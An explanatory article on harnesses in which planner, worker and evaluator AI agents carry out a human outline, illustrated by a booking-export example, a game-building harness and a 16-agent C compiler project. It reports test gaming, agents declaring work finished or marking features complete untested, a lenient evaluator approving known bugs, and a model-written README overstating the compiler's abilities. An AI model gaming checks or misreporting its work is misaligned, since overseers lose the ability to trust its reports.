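# AI agents that carry out a human outline: planning, execution and self-testing in practice

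## How a person hands an outline to planning and working agents

To delegate a project to AI agents, a person writes an outline that states the goal, the constraints and what counts as done, and language models do most of the rest. One model turns the outline into a plan, which is an ordered list of tasks. Other models carry out the tasks, test what they made and report back. A few of the well-documented examples from 2025 and 2026 come from research, but most come from software, where a computer can run the finished work and show within seconds whether it crashes.

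The person saves time mainly by not watching the agents work, so they depend on other checks to catch mistakes. Most of the difficulty in this way of working comes from programs that run but produce a slightly wrong number, because these errors are much harder to catch than crashes.

A language model on its own has no memory between calls. It answers one prompt and stops, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* puts it. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It reads files, runs commands, sees the results and decides the next step. The harness is the program around the model that makes this possible. It starts agents, gives them tools and instructions, passes on results and runs checks. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses built mainly for programming. Some engineers use "harness" more narrowly and call the instructions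 and tool descriptions "scaffolding", but Anthropic and OpenAI use the broad sense.

Every model also has a context window, a limit on how much text it can consider at once. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide for users of Claude Code, treats this as the scarcest resource in a session. One debugging session can fill the window with tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments used to measure text), and as it fills, the model makes more mistakes and loses track of earlier instructions. This is the main practical reason for splitting a project between agents. Each agent starts with an empty window, does its part and hands back a summary, but whoever reads the summary doesn't get anything it leaves out.

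The agents then take four different jobs. A planner makes and revises the plan but does not carry it out. A worker, also called an executor, generator, builder or implementer, carries out one task. An evaluator uses or runs the finished work and grades it, while a reviewer reads the change and looks for reasons it is wrong. One model can do all four jobs if the harness starts it four times with different instructions, though some teams use different models for planning and execution.

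### A spreadsheet export for a booking site

Suppose the owner of a small guesthouse wants to get her bookings out of her website and into a spreadsheet. She writes five lines:

1. Goal: let me download the bookings for any month as a spreadsheet file.
2. Where: a button on the existing bookings page.
3. Constraints: only logged-in staff can download; no card details in the file.
4. Not included: changing bookings, sending files by email.
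5. Done when: the March file opens in a spreadsheet program and its total matches the March total on the accounts page.

The last line, which defines when the task is done, matters more than the other four. OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends including a "done when" entry, such as tests that pass or a bug that no longer appears. Anthropic similarly advises ending a specification with a step that proves the whole feature works. An owner who does not know what to write can have the model interview her and draft the specification from her answers.

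The planner reads the site's code without changing it and returns a plan:

1. Fetch the bookings for a chosen month from the database.
2. Turn them into a file with one row per booking.
3. Add a download address that refuses anyone who has not logged in.
4. Add the button and a month selector.
5. Download March through the button and compare the total with the accounts page.

The owner can now approve the plan, edit it or send it back. This is her first chance to step in since writing the outline, and changes are easiest at this point because no code exists yet. A careful reader might ask whether "the bookings for March" include a stay that begins in February and ends in March, but suppose she doesn't notice the ambiguity.

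The planner attaches an acceptance test to the second task, which the task must pass before it counts as finished. Given three made-up bookings, one of them under the name "Okafor, Ada", the file must contain a header and three rows of six columns each. The test includes a name with a comma because this kind of file separates its columns with commas, so a comma inside a name can push everything after it one cell to the right.

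The worker writes the code and runs the test, which fails because one row has seven columns. It reads the error, puts quotation marks around the name and reruns the test, which passes. It then runs the site's older tests to check for a regression, meaning something that worked before but now fails. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the same cycle as gathering context, taking action and verifying results, with the model deciding after each result what to do next. The owner can interrupt at any point, either by stopping the agent outright or by typing a correction, which it will read once the commands in progress have finished.

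When all five tasks are done, an evaluator starts with a fresh context window. It gets the outline and the running site but none of the workers' reasoning. It logs in, downloads the March file and finds a total of €11,840, while the accounts page shows €12,310. The missing €470 is from a guest who arrived on 27 February and left on 2 March. The worker had selected bookings by arrival date, but the accounts page counts them by departure date. A reviewer agent reads the code and reports that the export still loads card details from the database, even though it never writes them to the file.

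Both findings go back to a worker for repair. The owner can step in again here to decide what counts as a March booking, since only she knows which definition she wanted. If the harness sends the finding straight to the worker, the worker will probably copy the rule from the accounts page, which is a sensible guess and makes the totals match.

The final report arrives with a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that someone can review before they become part of the site. Continuous integration (CI), which automatically runs a project's tests whenever code changes, runs them all again. The owner can then closely review the code, open the March file, or read only the summary and accept. Anthropic advises asking the agent for evidence rather than a claim of success, such as the command it ran, the command's output, or a screenshot. Checking this evidence takes less time than repeating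 the test, although the agent still chooses what to show.

### Plan mode, subagents and scripted workflows

Current coding tools have most of this built in. The planning step is usually a "plan mode". According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in this mode reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan, and in ordinary sessions it blocks edits to the source until the person approves. The person can approve the plan and let the agent run, approve it but confirm each edit by hand, or keep planning. Codex and the coding agent described in xAI's *Plan Mode* also have a plan mode. Anthropic and xAI both tell users to skip plan mode for small, obvious changes such as renaming something.

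Workers and reviewers come as "subagents", agents that another agent starts. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that each has its own context window, instructions and set of tools. For instance, the built-in subagent for planning research cannot write or edit files. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Subagents* listed a "worker" for implementation and an "explorer" for reading code among Codex's built-in types, and gave an example of adding a reviewer that can read everything but not make changes. Restricting a subagent's tools matters more than calling it a reviewer, because a reviewer that cannot edit the code cannot quietly fix what it should report. The programmer Willison notes that coding agents now widely support subagents.

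Anthropic released scripted workflows for bigger jobs in late May 2026, judging by the date of its article *A harness for every task* (2026). With ordinary subagents, the main agent decides turn by turn what to start next, and every result takes up room in its context window. In a workflow, the model first writes the plan as a short program, with loops and branches, and the harness then runs it. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* gives default limits of 16 agents at once and 1,000 in total. The person may be able to read the planned phases and the script before the run. Once it starts, they can intervene only by answering a permission request or stopping the run. Someone who wants to sign off between stages has to run each stage as a separate workflow.

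The smaller approvals are disappearing too. Claude Code used to start in a mode that asked before most file edits and commands. In recent versions, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start by default in "auto mode", where a second model reviews most actions and blocks those that look risky. Anthropic's reason is that after the tenth approval, "you're not really reviewing anymore, you're just clicking through." The second model blocks some attempts to get around a check, such as disabling CI or merging a pull request that no human has approved. But it judges whether an action is dangerous, so it would let through a mistake such as selecting bookings by the wrong date.

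### Seven kinds of check

The guesthouse error is useful for comparing checks because nothing crashed and the code did what its author intended. The table lists the checks from most to least dependent on the worker.

| Check | Who decides what is right | Would it find the February guest? |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's own opinion | The worker | No. The code looks finished |
| Tests the worker wrote | The worker | No. The tests also go by arrival date |
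| Tests given to the worker | The planner or a person | Only if a test booking crosses the end of a month |
| A separate agent | Another agent, often the same model | Perhaps. It may make the same guess |
| Held-out tests | Whoever wrote them; the worker cannot see them | Only if a test booking crosses the end of a month |
| An oracle | A trusted source of right answers | Yes, for any month that someone compares |
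| A person | The owner | Yes, if she looks at the right row |

An agent without a check it can run stops when the work looks done, and Anthropic's *Glossary* observes that the agent is then the only judge of whether it has finished. Self-testing helps a good deal, whether the worker writes the tests or is given them. It catches errors like the comma in Ada Okafor's name, but not a misunderstanding that went into both the code and the test.

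The worker can read given tests, so it can make a check pass without doing what the check was meant to verify, for example by writing code that returns the expected three rows and nothing else. This is called test gaming. Held-out tests are meant to prevent this because the agents cannot see them while they work, but they still contain only the cases their author thought of. An oracle supplies answers for cases nobody wrote down. The accounts page is an oracle because it shows the right total for every month since the guesthouse opened, but most new software has nothing similar to compare against.

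The separate agent is the hardest row to place. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* distinguishes the checks a session runs on itself from a final check in a fresh context window, which it says does not inherit the assumptions behind the code. This vendor claim is only half convincing, because a fresh window removes the worker's reasoning but not the model's habits. If worker and evaluator are the same model reading the same vague outline, both may take "March" to mean arrivals. The evaluator in the example succeeded because line five of the outline directed it to the accounts page. Anthropic also warns that a separate reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even in sound work, and that trying to fix them all produces needless code.

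The table orders the checks by independence, which is a poor guide to their strength. A tired owner who glances at the summary will find fewer problems than a good set of held-out tests. What happens when a check fails also matters. Users of Claude Code can just ask for a check in the prompt, have a separate evaluator test a goal after every turn, or install a script that keeps the agent from stopping until the check passes. But after the script has blocked the agent eight times in a row, the harness lets the turn end anyway, so an agent can stop without its work having passed.

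### How errors add up over forty tasks

The export had five tasks. Larger projects have dozens or hundreds, so a small error rate per task can add up to a large chance of an error somewhere in the project. If a plan has 40 tasks and a worker gets each one right 98% of the time, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.98^40, or about 45%. The finished project will therefore contain at least one error more often than not.

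A check that catches and repairs 90% of the errors cuts the failure rate per task from 2% to 0.2% and raises the chance of a flawless 40-task project from about 45% to 92% (0.998^40 ≈ 0.92). With that check, the plan could grow to 400 tasks before the chance fell back to 45%, which is why people who build these systems put so much effort into checking.

These figures are illustrative and rest on assumptions that real projects break. The first is that errors are independent. If a single misreading spoils eight tasks at once, then for the same average error rate, more projects are flawless but the bad ones are much worse. The second is that any error ruins the project, though a misspelt column heading would do the owner no harm. For someone who can accept a few flaws, a more useful measure is the expected number of errors, which is 0.8 without the check and 0.08 with it. The third assumption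 is that repairs never break anything else.

The most doubtful assumption behind the 90% is that the check is equally likely to catch every error. Suppose instead that a share *s* of the errors comes from blind spots common to the worker and the check, and that the check misses all of these but catches 90% of the rest. The failure rate per task is then 0.02 × (*s* + 0.1 × (1 − *s*)). The last column adds a second check with the same blind spots, which catches 90% of the other errors that the first one missed.

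| Share of errors in common blind spots | Flawless project, one check | Flawless project, two checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 99% |
| A quarter | 77% | 81% |
| Half | 64% | 67% |
| All | 45% | 45% |

If half the errors lie in common blind spots, the second check adds three percentage points, and a third or tenth check would add almost nothing. The ceiling is 0.99^40, or about 67%, however many copies of the same reviewer check the work. Exceeding it requires at least one check that makes different mistakes from the worker. The accounts page met this requirement because someone had built it earlier, for another purpose, with a different idea of what counts as a booking in March.

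## A planner, a builder and an evaluator making small web applications

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes a harness with the same three roles as the guesthouse example. A planner writes a product specification, a worker builds the application in stages, and an evaluator clicks through the running application. Rajasekaran, who works at Anthropic Labs, wanted the agents to turn a prompt of one to four sentences into a complete web application without human help. All three agents ran on the same model, so the evaluator probably shared many of the worker's blind spots, but it had the advantage of using the application instead of only reading the code.

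The case is unusually well documented, but it is one developer's report on his own employer's model. He describes a single run of each arrangement, and he judged the results mostly by trying the applications himself. That is enough to show how the parts work and what kinds of mistakes got through, but not how often that happens.

### Passing work between sessions

Anthropic's previous harness, from late 2025, had two agents. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares a long software project to engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the last shift. Most complex projects don't fit in one context window, so the agents must work in separate sessions. In some sessions, an agent tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, leaving broken code and no notes. In later sessions, agents saw how much already existed and declared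 the project finished. The paper also records sessions in which agents marked features as complete without testing them end to end.

Anthropic's remedy was to keep the project's memory in files. An initializer agent ran once, turning the request into a list of features and creating a progress log, a startup script and a repository that stored every version of the code. A coding agent then worked through the list, one feature per session. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two Anthropic staff (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026), describes the routine. The agent reads the log, starts the application and checks that it still works. It picks one feature whose tests do not pass yet, builds it, tries it in a browser, saves the code and marks the feature as passing. For a chat program, the test might be to send a message, reload the page and see whether the message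 is still there.

This dealt with the first two failures fairly well, but the agent that built a feature also decided whether it worked. Anthropic did not settle whether separate testing agents would do better, as BestHub's *How Effective Harnesses Keep Long‑Running AI Agents Productive* notes. Rajasekaran's harness was an attempt to answer that question.

He started from three problems. First, models lose coherence on long tasks as the context window fills. Second, some models stop early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up its work as it neared what it took to be its context limit, even with much left to do, a behaviour sometimes called "context anxiety". Third, agents praise their own work, even when a person would call it mediocre.

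A harness can deal with a full context window in two ways. It can summarise the older part of the session, which engineers call compaction, so that the same agent carries on with a shorter history. Or it can clear the window and start a new agent, whose only record of the session is a hand-off file written by the previous one. Compaction is simpler and keeps some continuity, but with Sonnet 4.5 the agent still hurried to finish. Clearing the window fixed this, but it made the harness slower and more complicated, and the new agent lost anything that wasn't in the hand-off file.

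Either method can discard a detail that matters later. A summary of the guesthouse project might keep "export works, tests pass" and drop the remark that the accounts page counts bookings by departure date. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that it is hard to tell in advance which details later steps will need, and describes a service that stores the full session log outside the context window so an agent can go back to it.

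Agents may not make much use of such a store. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of managing context on four models, with windows from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. One method removed old command output but let the agent retrieve it. The agents rarely did, and their success rate did not improve. Managing the context helped most when the window was small, mainly because it stopped runs from overflowing the window and crashing. The tasks were repairs to existing code and work in a terminal, so a forgotten detail may do more harm in a six-hour build.

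### Agreeing on "done" before writing code

The two-agent harness had needed a detailed specification from the user. Rajasekaran gave that job to the planner and told it to be ambitious about scope and to focus on the product and its high-level design. He kept it away from technical detail because a mistake there would spread into everything built on the plan. According to Wilson, the earlier initializer could list hundreds of features, and later sessions had to carry out its design mistakes. If the guesthouse planner had written "select bookings by arrival date" into the plan, no worker would have had a reason to question it.

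A planner with this much freedom also decides most of what the person gets. The planner expanded Rajasekaran's one-sentence prompt for a game maker into a specification with 16 features in ten stages. It included sound effects, shareable links and an AI level designer, none of which the prompt mentioned. The level designer was partly the result of his instructions, because he had told the planner to look for places to add AI features.

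An evaluator cannot test a high-level specification such as "users can edit levels", because it doesn't specify which buttons to press. So before each stage the worker wrote a file proposing what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator read the proposal and could object that the scope was too large, a test too weak or an unusual case missing. They exchanged files until the evaluator had no more objections, and the worker wrote code only after that. The agreement for the third stage, the level editor, had 27 criteria, including that dragging the mouse with the rectangle tool should fill the whole rectangle with tiles.

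The agents handed off all work through files, each reading what the other had written, and the harness regularly gave the original specification to both again. The evaluator did not see the builder's reasoning. Prabaker's team had tried sharing it but preferred not to, because a critic that reads the builder's reasoning can also adopt its mistaken confidence. In the later port of Bun to Rust, reviewer agents similarly saw only the change.

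When the builder finished a stage, it checked its own work and handed it to the evaluator. The evaluator used a browser-control tool called Playwright to click through the application as a user would. It also tested the server's responses and the contents of the database. According to Anthropic's account, the evaluator graded product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, each with a minimum score. If any score fell below its minimum, the stage failed and the builder got a detailed report of what to fix.

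In practice, this makes the evaluator's tests a case of "tests given to the worker", except that another agent helped write them and no person approved them. If both agents shared a misreading, the resulting application would still pass.

### The same game maker, built twice

Rajasekaran asked for a tool for making simple retro games, with a level editor, a sprite editor (sprites are the small pictures that move around in a game), character behaviours and a mode for playing the games. He gave the prompt once to a single agent and once to the full harness, both running on Claude Opus 4.5.

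| | Time | Cost | Could he play the game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20 minutes | $9 | No |
| Full harness | 6 hours | $200 | Yes, with flaws |

The single agent's version looked fine at first. The editors opened and the characters appeared on the screen, but nothing reacted to the keyboard. The code that defined the characters had lost its connection to the code that ran the game, and nothing in the interface showed this.

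The harness's version had better editors, and its game was playable. It still had faults that a person would notice within minutes. A character that jumped onto a platform sank partly into it, and one level had a wall too high to jump over. As in the single agent's version, the user had to make sprites before filling a level, and nothing on the screen explained this.

The evaluator's reports from this run were specific enough for the worker to act on. The rectangle tool placed tiles only at the start and end of a drag. The delete key did nothing because the code required two values and a click set only one. A request to reorder animation frames failed because the server tried to read the word "reorder" as a frame number. The evaluator found this last bug by using the application. Prabaker says the code behind it had passed its unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately.

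It is hard to tell which part of the harness made the difference, because the full version cost over 20 times as much and also had a longer specification, a design guide and an evaluator. A fairer comparison would have given the single agent $200 as well, or 22 attempts, or just an instruction to start the game and press an arrow key. I suspect that instruction alone would recover a good part of the gain, but nobody reports having tried it. Prabaker presented the harness as an expensive experiment, not as the normal way to build an application.

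### An evaluator that excused real bugs

The separate evaluator worked poorly at first. In early runs it would find a real bug, write that the bug was not a big deal and approve the work. It also tested superficially and missed bugs that only unusual input would reveal. Nobody helped the agents during a run, but between runs Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgements that differed from his and revised its instructions. This took several rounds and a good deal of his time before he found its grades reasonable.

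He found this much easier than making the worker critical of its own work. Even after tuning, the evaluator missed small layout faults, awkward interactions and bugs in features several menus deep.

The method came from an earlier experiment with web page design, where no test can settle whether a page is good. Rajasekaran wrote four criteria and gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores, so that its scores would match his own judgment. The worker and the evaluator then went through 5 to 15 rounds. Scores generally rose, although he regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. The criteria also had effects he hadn't planned. For example, the phrase "museum quality" made the designs look more alike.

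Independent research supports his complaint about lenient judges and gives a better idea of the size of the problem. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 software repairs, then asked a fresh agent running the same model how likely each repair was to be correct.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
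| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Rajasekaran used Opus 4.5 for the game maker. But the judges in this experiment could only read the code, while his evaluator could run the application and see it fail. The figures therefore probably overstate how lenient his evaluator was.

Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the judge to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The share of failed repairs that judges gave at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad repairs. The other two models' estimates fell more for bad repairs, as they should, though with 100 tasks the difference could be chance. So an instruction to be sceptical doesn't necessarily make a judge better at telling good work from bad. Rajasekaran's method of correcting particular misjudgements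 is slower, but it is aimed at improving that ability.

An evaluator from another company might have been a little stricter. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, which can be checked by running the tests. Most models wrongly passed their own failing code more often than failing code from unrelated models. The rate was 1.8 times as high for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 20 times as high for GPT-5, while a few models showed no such tendency. In a second experiment, on instruction following, a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

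Some of this apparent favouritism may be repeated error, because a model that misread a problem when it wrote the code will often misread it again when it grades. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Many judges favoured the replacement nearly as often. About half of the earlier results they re-examined lost statistical significance, although a smaller real bias remained. Their experiments used older models and asked judges to choose between two answers rather than pass or fail one. Kaddour and colleagues likewise found that Gemini rated GPT's repairs higher than its own, and that the judges were too optimistic about every model's repairs.

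The cause matters to someone building a harness because the remedies differ. Hiding who wrote the code might reduce favouritism, but correcting a shared misreading requires evidence from outside the models, such as a game not responding to the arrow keys.

A lenient check can still be useful. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) studied customer-service agents that handle refunds and order changes in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*. At the end of each task, the agent's own model read up to eight of the last messages and accepted or rejected the result. It rejected 61% of the wrong results and 17% of the correct ones, and the check cost less than a cent per task. If a check caught and repaired 61% of errors in the forty-task project from the previous section, the chance of a flawless result would rise from 45% to about 73%, compared with 92% at the 90% rate assumed there.

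### What a newer model made unnecessary

Rajasekaran sees each part of a harness as an assumption about what the model cannot do alone, and such assumptions go out of date. The first part he removed was the step that cleared the context. In his account, Opus 4.5 no longer hurried to finish, so he let the agents run in one continuous session and summarised the history when it grew too long. Anthropic later called the clearing step "dead weight" with that model. Prabaker, however, dated the change to the next model, Opus 4.6, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026) contradicts Rajasekaran by describing clearing as part of the new harness.

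He first tried to simplify the rest by cutting many parts at once, but the results got worse and he could not tell which part he should have kept. After that he removed one part at a time. When Opus 4.6 came out, he dropped the stages and let the worker build the whole application in one go, with the evaluator checking at the end instead of after each stage. He kept the planner because without it the worker started coding immediately and built a smaller application.

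To test the simpler harness, he asked for a music production program that runs in a browser. Building it took just under four hours and cost about $124.

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 h 7 min | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 8.8 min | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 h 2 min | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 6.8 min | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 min | $5.88 |
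| Third evaluation | 9.6 min | $4.06 |

The three evaluations together cost about $10, or 8% of the total. The second and third builds, which acted on those evaluations, cost about $43 together. Whether an evaluator is worth the money therefore depends on the cost of the repairs as well as the evaluations.

In the first evaluation, the evaluator praised the design but found that several central features were only for display. Users could not move recorded clips along the timeline, and there were no controls for the instruments and no graphical editors for the effects. In the second, it found that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound, and that users still could not split clips or drag their edges to resize them. As with the unplayable game, the worker had built the visible part of a feature without the code that makes it work.

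Rajasekaran was eventually able to make a short song by instructing the program's built-in agent. Prabaker and Wilson acknowledge that the music was poor. Claude cannot hear, so the evaluator could confirm that the drum track existed but could not judge how it sounded.

Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only when a task is beyond what the model does reliably alone. That limit changes with each model, so someone has to retest which parts of the system still help. Fan and colleagues found something similar for planning in a controlled comparison of models of different sizes. An explicit task list helped the weaker models solve more problems. The stronger ones solved about as many without it, and for them the list mainly saved money by reducing repeated checks after an edit. In that study, the agent kept its own list and worked on a problem that was already well defined,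 so the result is more relevant to Rajasekaran's stages than to his planner, whose main contribution was deciding what to build.

The extra parts can still help a strong model on larger jobs. *Harness-of-Harness* (2026) tested a harness on 45 game-building tasks with GPT-5.5, a newer model than either model Rajasekaran used. The average score was 71.5 out of 100. It fell to 63.4 without plan updates between rounds, and to 65.2 without evidence carried from one round into the next.

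All of these applications were new, so they had no existing users or features to disrupt. Wilson said that the full pattern mainly suits such projects unless a team does a lot of its own testing and customisation. For an existing product, he suggested smaller steps, with an agent proposing one change at a time and both automated checks and a person reviewing it before it goes in. When the question of production use came up, Prabaker did not name any internal Anthropic tool that the harness had built from start to finish.

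## Sixteen agents writing a C compiler against tests

Thousands of test programs with known right answers already exist for C compilers, unlike for Rajasekaran's web applications. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which Nicholas Carlini published in February 2026, describes how he used such tests in place of a planner. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler of 100,000 lines. The experiment cost just under $20,000, or about $10 per session, and each session produced an average of about 50 lines of finished code.

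Carlini, a researcher on Anthropic's Safeguards team, wanted a project that the model could barely manage. He had already tried this one on earlier Claude 4 models. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that could pass large test suites, but it still failed on every large real program. So he knew before he started that a good test score did not guarantee a usable compiler.

### From C code to a running program

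People write programs in C, but a processor runs only machine code, a long series of numbers that stand for very small steps. harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an independent test of the finished compiler, divides the translation into four stages:

1. The preprocessor copies in "headers", shared files that the program asks for by name.
2. The compiler proper turns the C code into assembly, a readable list of processor instructions.
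3. The assembler turns those instructions into machine code.
4. The linker joins the separately translated files into one program and fills in the addresses where each file can find the others.

For the line `total = price * 3`, the compiler might produce instructions to fetch the price, multiply it by three and store the total. It can keep the price in a register, one of the few very fast storage locations inside the processor, or repeatedly copy it to ordinary memory and back. Both give the same total, but the second is slower. A compiler must also reject programs that break the rules of C, such as one that multiplies an entire customer record by three.

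The usual free C compiler is GCC, which programmers have been improving since 1987. Carlini asked the agents to write a compiler from scratch in the language Rust that would optimise its output, accept the same programs as GCC and compile the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). He specified a few design points and left the rest to the agents, which had no internet access.

### An endless loop and a folder of claims

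Carlini ran each agent in a "Ralph loop". A script of a few lines started a Claude Code session with a fixed prompt, and whenever a session ended, it started another with the same prompt and an empty context window. The loop was meant to run indefinitely, but one agent ended its own by accidentally shutting down the script. The prompt described the goal and told the agent to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, decide what to do next and continue until the result was perfect. The script turned off permission requests, so Carlini kept each agent in a container, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine.

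Anthropic's earlier two-agent harness also restarted its agents with empty windows, but it gave them a feature list to work through. Carlini's agents had no such list. They coordinated through a shared repository:

1. An agent claims a task by writing a small text file, for example `parse_if_statement.txt`, in a folder of current tasks.
2. If two agents claim the same task, the version-control program Git accepts only one claim, and the other agent has to choose something else.
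3. The agent does the work in its own copy of the code, merges in what the others have changed, uploads the result and deletes its claim.
4. The loop starts a new session.

The agents often changed the same lines, and they usually resolved the conflicts themselves. They had no other way of communicating. No agent managed the overall goals, whereas Cursor's browser and SQLite experiments used separate planners. The agents usually picked what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem, but he gave a few of them standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code, writing documentation, criticising the design and making the compiled programs run faster.

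### Steering with tests

Because the agents had no plan, failing tests were the closest thing they had to assigned tasks, so Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the information around them. He collected good compiler test suites and wrote scripts that built well-known open-source programs. He also watched for mistakes that his tests missed and added tests for them. He thought the tests had to be nearly perfect because the agents would solve whatever problem the tests defined, even if it wasn't the one he intended.

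*Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), a review by an experienced compiler writer, includes a calculation that helps explain why this can work. The compiler has 351 source files. If a model gets each file right 90% of the time, it has practically no chance of getting all 351 right in one attempt. But it has about a 31% chance of getting a part made of 11 files right (0.9^11), and a 99% chance of doing so at least once in 13 attempts. The successful attempt must still be identified, and in this project the only way to do that was to run the tests.

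Carlini had to design the tests' output for agents that have limited context windows and can't track time. Printing thousands of lines would fill the context window, so his tests printed only a few and saved the details to a file. Each error appeared on a single line with the word ERROR and the reason, so an agent could find it with a simple search. The program that ran the tests also calculated the totals so that the agents didn't have to recompute them.

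Left alone, an agent would spend hours running tests instead of making progress. Carlini added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so the agent could tell when its own change had caused a regression. Samples differed between agents to cover more of the suite. If the samples were independent, 16 agents would together cover about 81% of the tests with 10% samples (1 − 0.9^16) and about 15% with 1% samples, so the project still needed full runs.

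New sessions also had to find out where the project stood, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed notes and progress files up to date. The finished code has one such file in each of its 32 source folders, averaging 560 lines. Carlini says the agents wrote these notes and that he gave very little design guidance. The compiler writer thought they were edited versions of the prompts and guessed that the human team had specified in detail how the parts should fit together.

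Towards the end, new features began to break old ones. Carlini added continuous integration and stricter rules that blocked changes that broke existing code. This came late for a project with 16 agents changing the same program. When he later tried to remove the compiler's remaining limitations, fixes and new features still frequently broke something else.

### Finding separate bugs in one broken kernel

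Dividing the work was easy while hundreds of small tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. Once the pass rate reached 99%, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program, such as SQLite or Redis. They stopped making progress when they moved on to the Linux kernel. The kernel is one large program, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it in their own way and overwrote each other's fixes.

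Carlini used GCC to help the agents make progress again. C compilers work on one file at a time, and files compiled by different compilers can normally be linked into the same program. So he could build most of the kernel with GCC, which he knew worked, and only a random selection of files with the new compiler. If that kernel worked, the problem was not in the selected files.

A kernel might have six files, for the timer, memory, disk, network, keyboard and screen, and the new compiler might compile the disk and network files incorrectly. If it compiles all six, the kernel stops as soon as it tries to use the disk, so the agents don't find the network bug. Instead, three agents can each pick two files at random for the new compiler and compile the other four with GCC.

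| Agent | Files built with the new compiler | Does the kernel work? | Next step | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Timer, disk | No | Build the disk file with GCC; the kernel works | The disk file is wrong |
| 2 | Memory, network | No | Build the memory file with GCC; the kernel still fails | The network file is wrong |
| 3 | Keyboard, screen | Yes | Draw two other files | Both files work here |

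Agents 1 and 2 can now fix different bugs at the same time, while agent 3 looks for another.

This works well only if the selection is small. The kernel that harshanu.space compiled had 2,844 C files. Suppose a compiler gets 20 of them wrong. If it compiles a random half of the files, the chance of avoiding all 20 is less than one in a million (0.5^20), and most failing kernels contain about ten bad files. If it compiles only 5%, the kernel works 36% of the time and contains exactly one bad file 38% of the time. When there is only one, an agent can find it among the roughly 142 selected files by halving the selection seven or eight times.

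Some files failed only in pairs, when the agents' compiler compiled both. In the small kernel, the timer file's compiled code might leave stray data in half of a register, and the memory file's code might wrongly read the whole register. Either file works when GCC compiles the other, because GCC's code either clears the stray data or ignores it. To find such pairs, the agents needed delta debugging, which means removing files from a failing set until every remaining file is necessary for the failure. If the kernel fails when the agents' compiler handles the timer, memory, keyboard and screen files, an agent can switch the keyboard file and then the screen file to GCC, and the kernel still fails. Switching either of the remaining files to GCC makes the kernel work, so those two are the pair.

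The accounts page in the guesthouse example showed that the March total was wrong, but not which line of code was responsible. GCC was a different kind of oracle because it supplied working replacements for individual parts, which located the fault. Such oracles are even rarer, because their parts have to fit into the unfinished program. The test still checked only whether the kernel worked, so a file that ran slowly or failed in rare conditions could pass.

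### What the compiler could do

Carlini reports that the finished compiler built a working Linux 6.9 for three families of processors. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture test", and compiled large programs such as the PostgreSQL database and the game Doom.

The agents' compiler still relied on GCC for some steps. On ordinary PC processors, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode and allows only 32 kilobytes of code for that stage. The agents' compiler produced over 60 kilobytes, so it called GCC instead. Its assembler and linker were still unreliable, and Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. Even with every optimisation on, the programs the agents' compiler produced ran less efficiently than GCC's with optimisation off.

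Carlini says the compiler is not yet a drop-in replacement for a real one. But the project's introductory file, Anthropic's *Claude's C Compiler*, calls it a "drop-in GCC replacement" and says the built-in assembler and linker need no outside tools. Opus 4.6 wrote that file too, except for one paragraph in which a person warns that the documentation may be false, says nobody has validated the code and recommends not using it. The agents kept working after Carlini published his article, so the claims about the assembler and linker could describe a later version than the one he described.

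### What the tests had not measured

The tests mainly checked whether a valid program, compiled in the agents' own environment, gave the right output. Outsiders mostly agree with Carlini on this. *Evaluating Claude’s C Compiler Against GCC* (2026) compared the compilers' results on small programs that did things like decimal arithmetic or calls between files, and they nearly always matched. The compiler writer tried rarely used features of C and found that the compiler supported many of them, in surprisingly well-organised code.

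Within hours of the release, a user reported that the README's example, a few lines that print a greeting, did not compile. As harshanu.space explains, the compiler could not find two headers on newly installed Fedora and Ubuntu systems. Programs that used the same system header did compile in the comparison of small programs, which ran on Google's servers, so the failure depended on the computer. The agents' tests could only show that the compiler found its headers on the machines where the tests ran.

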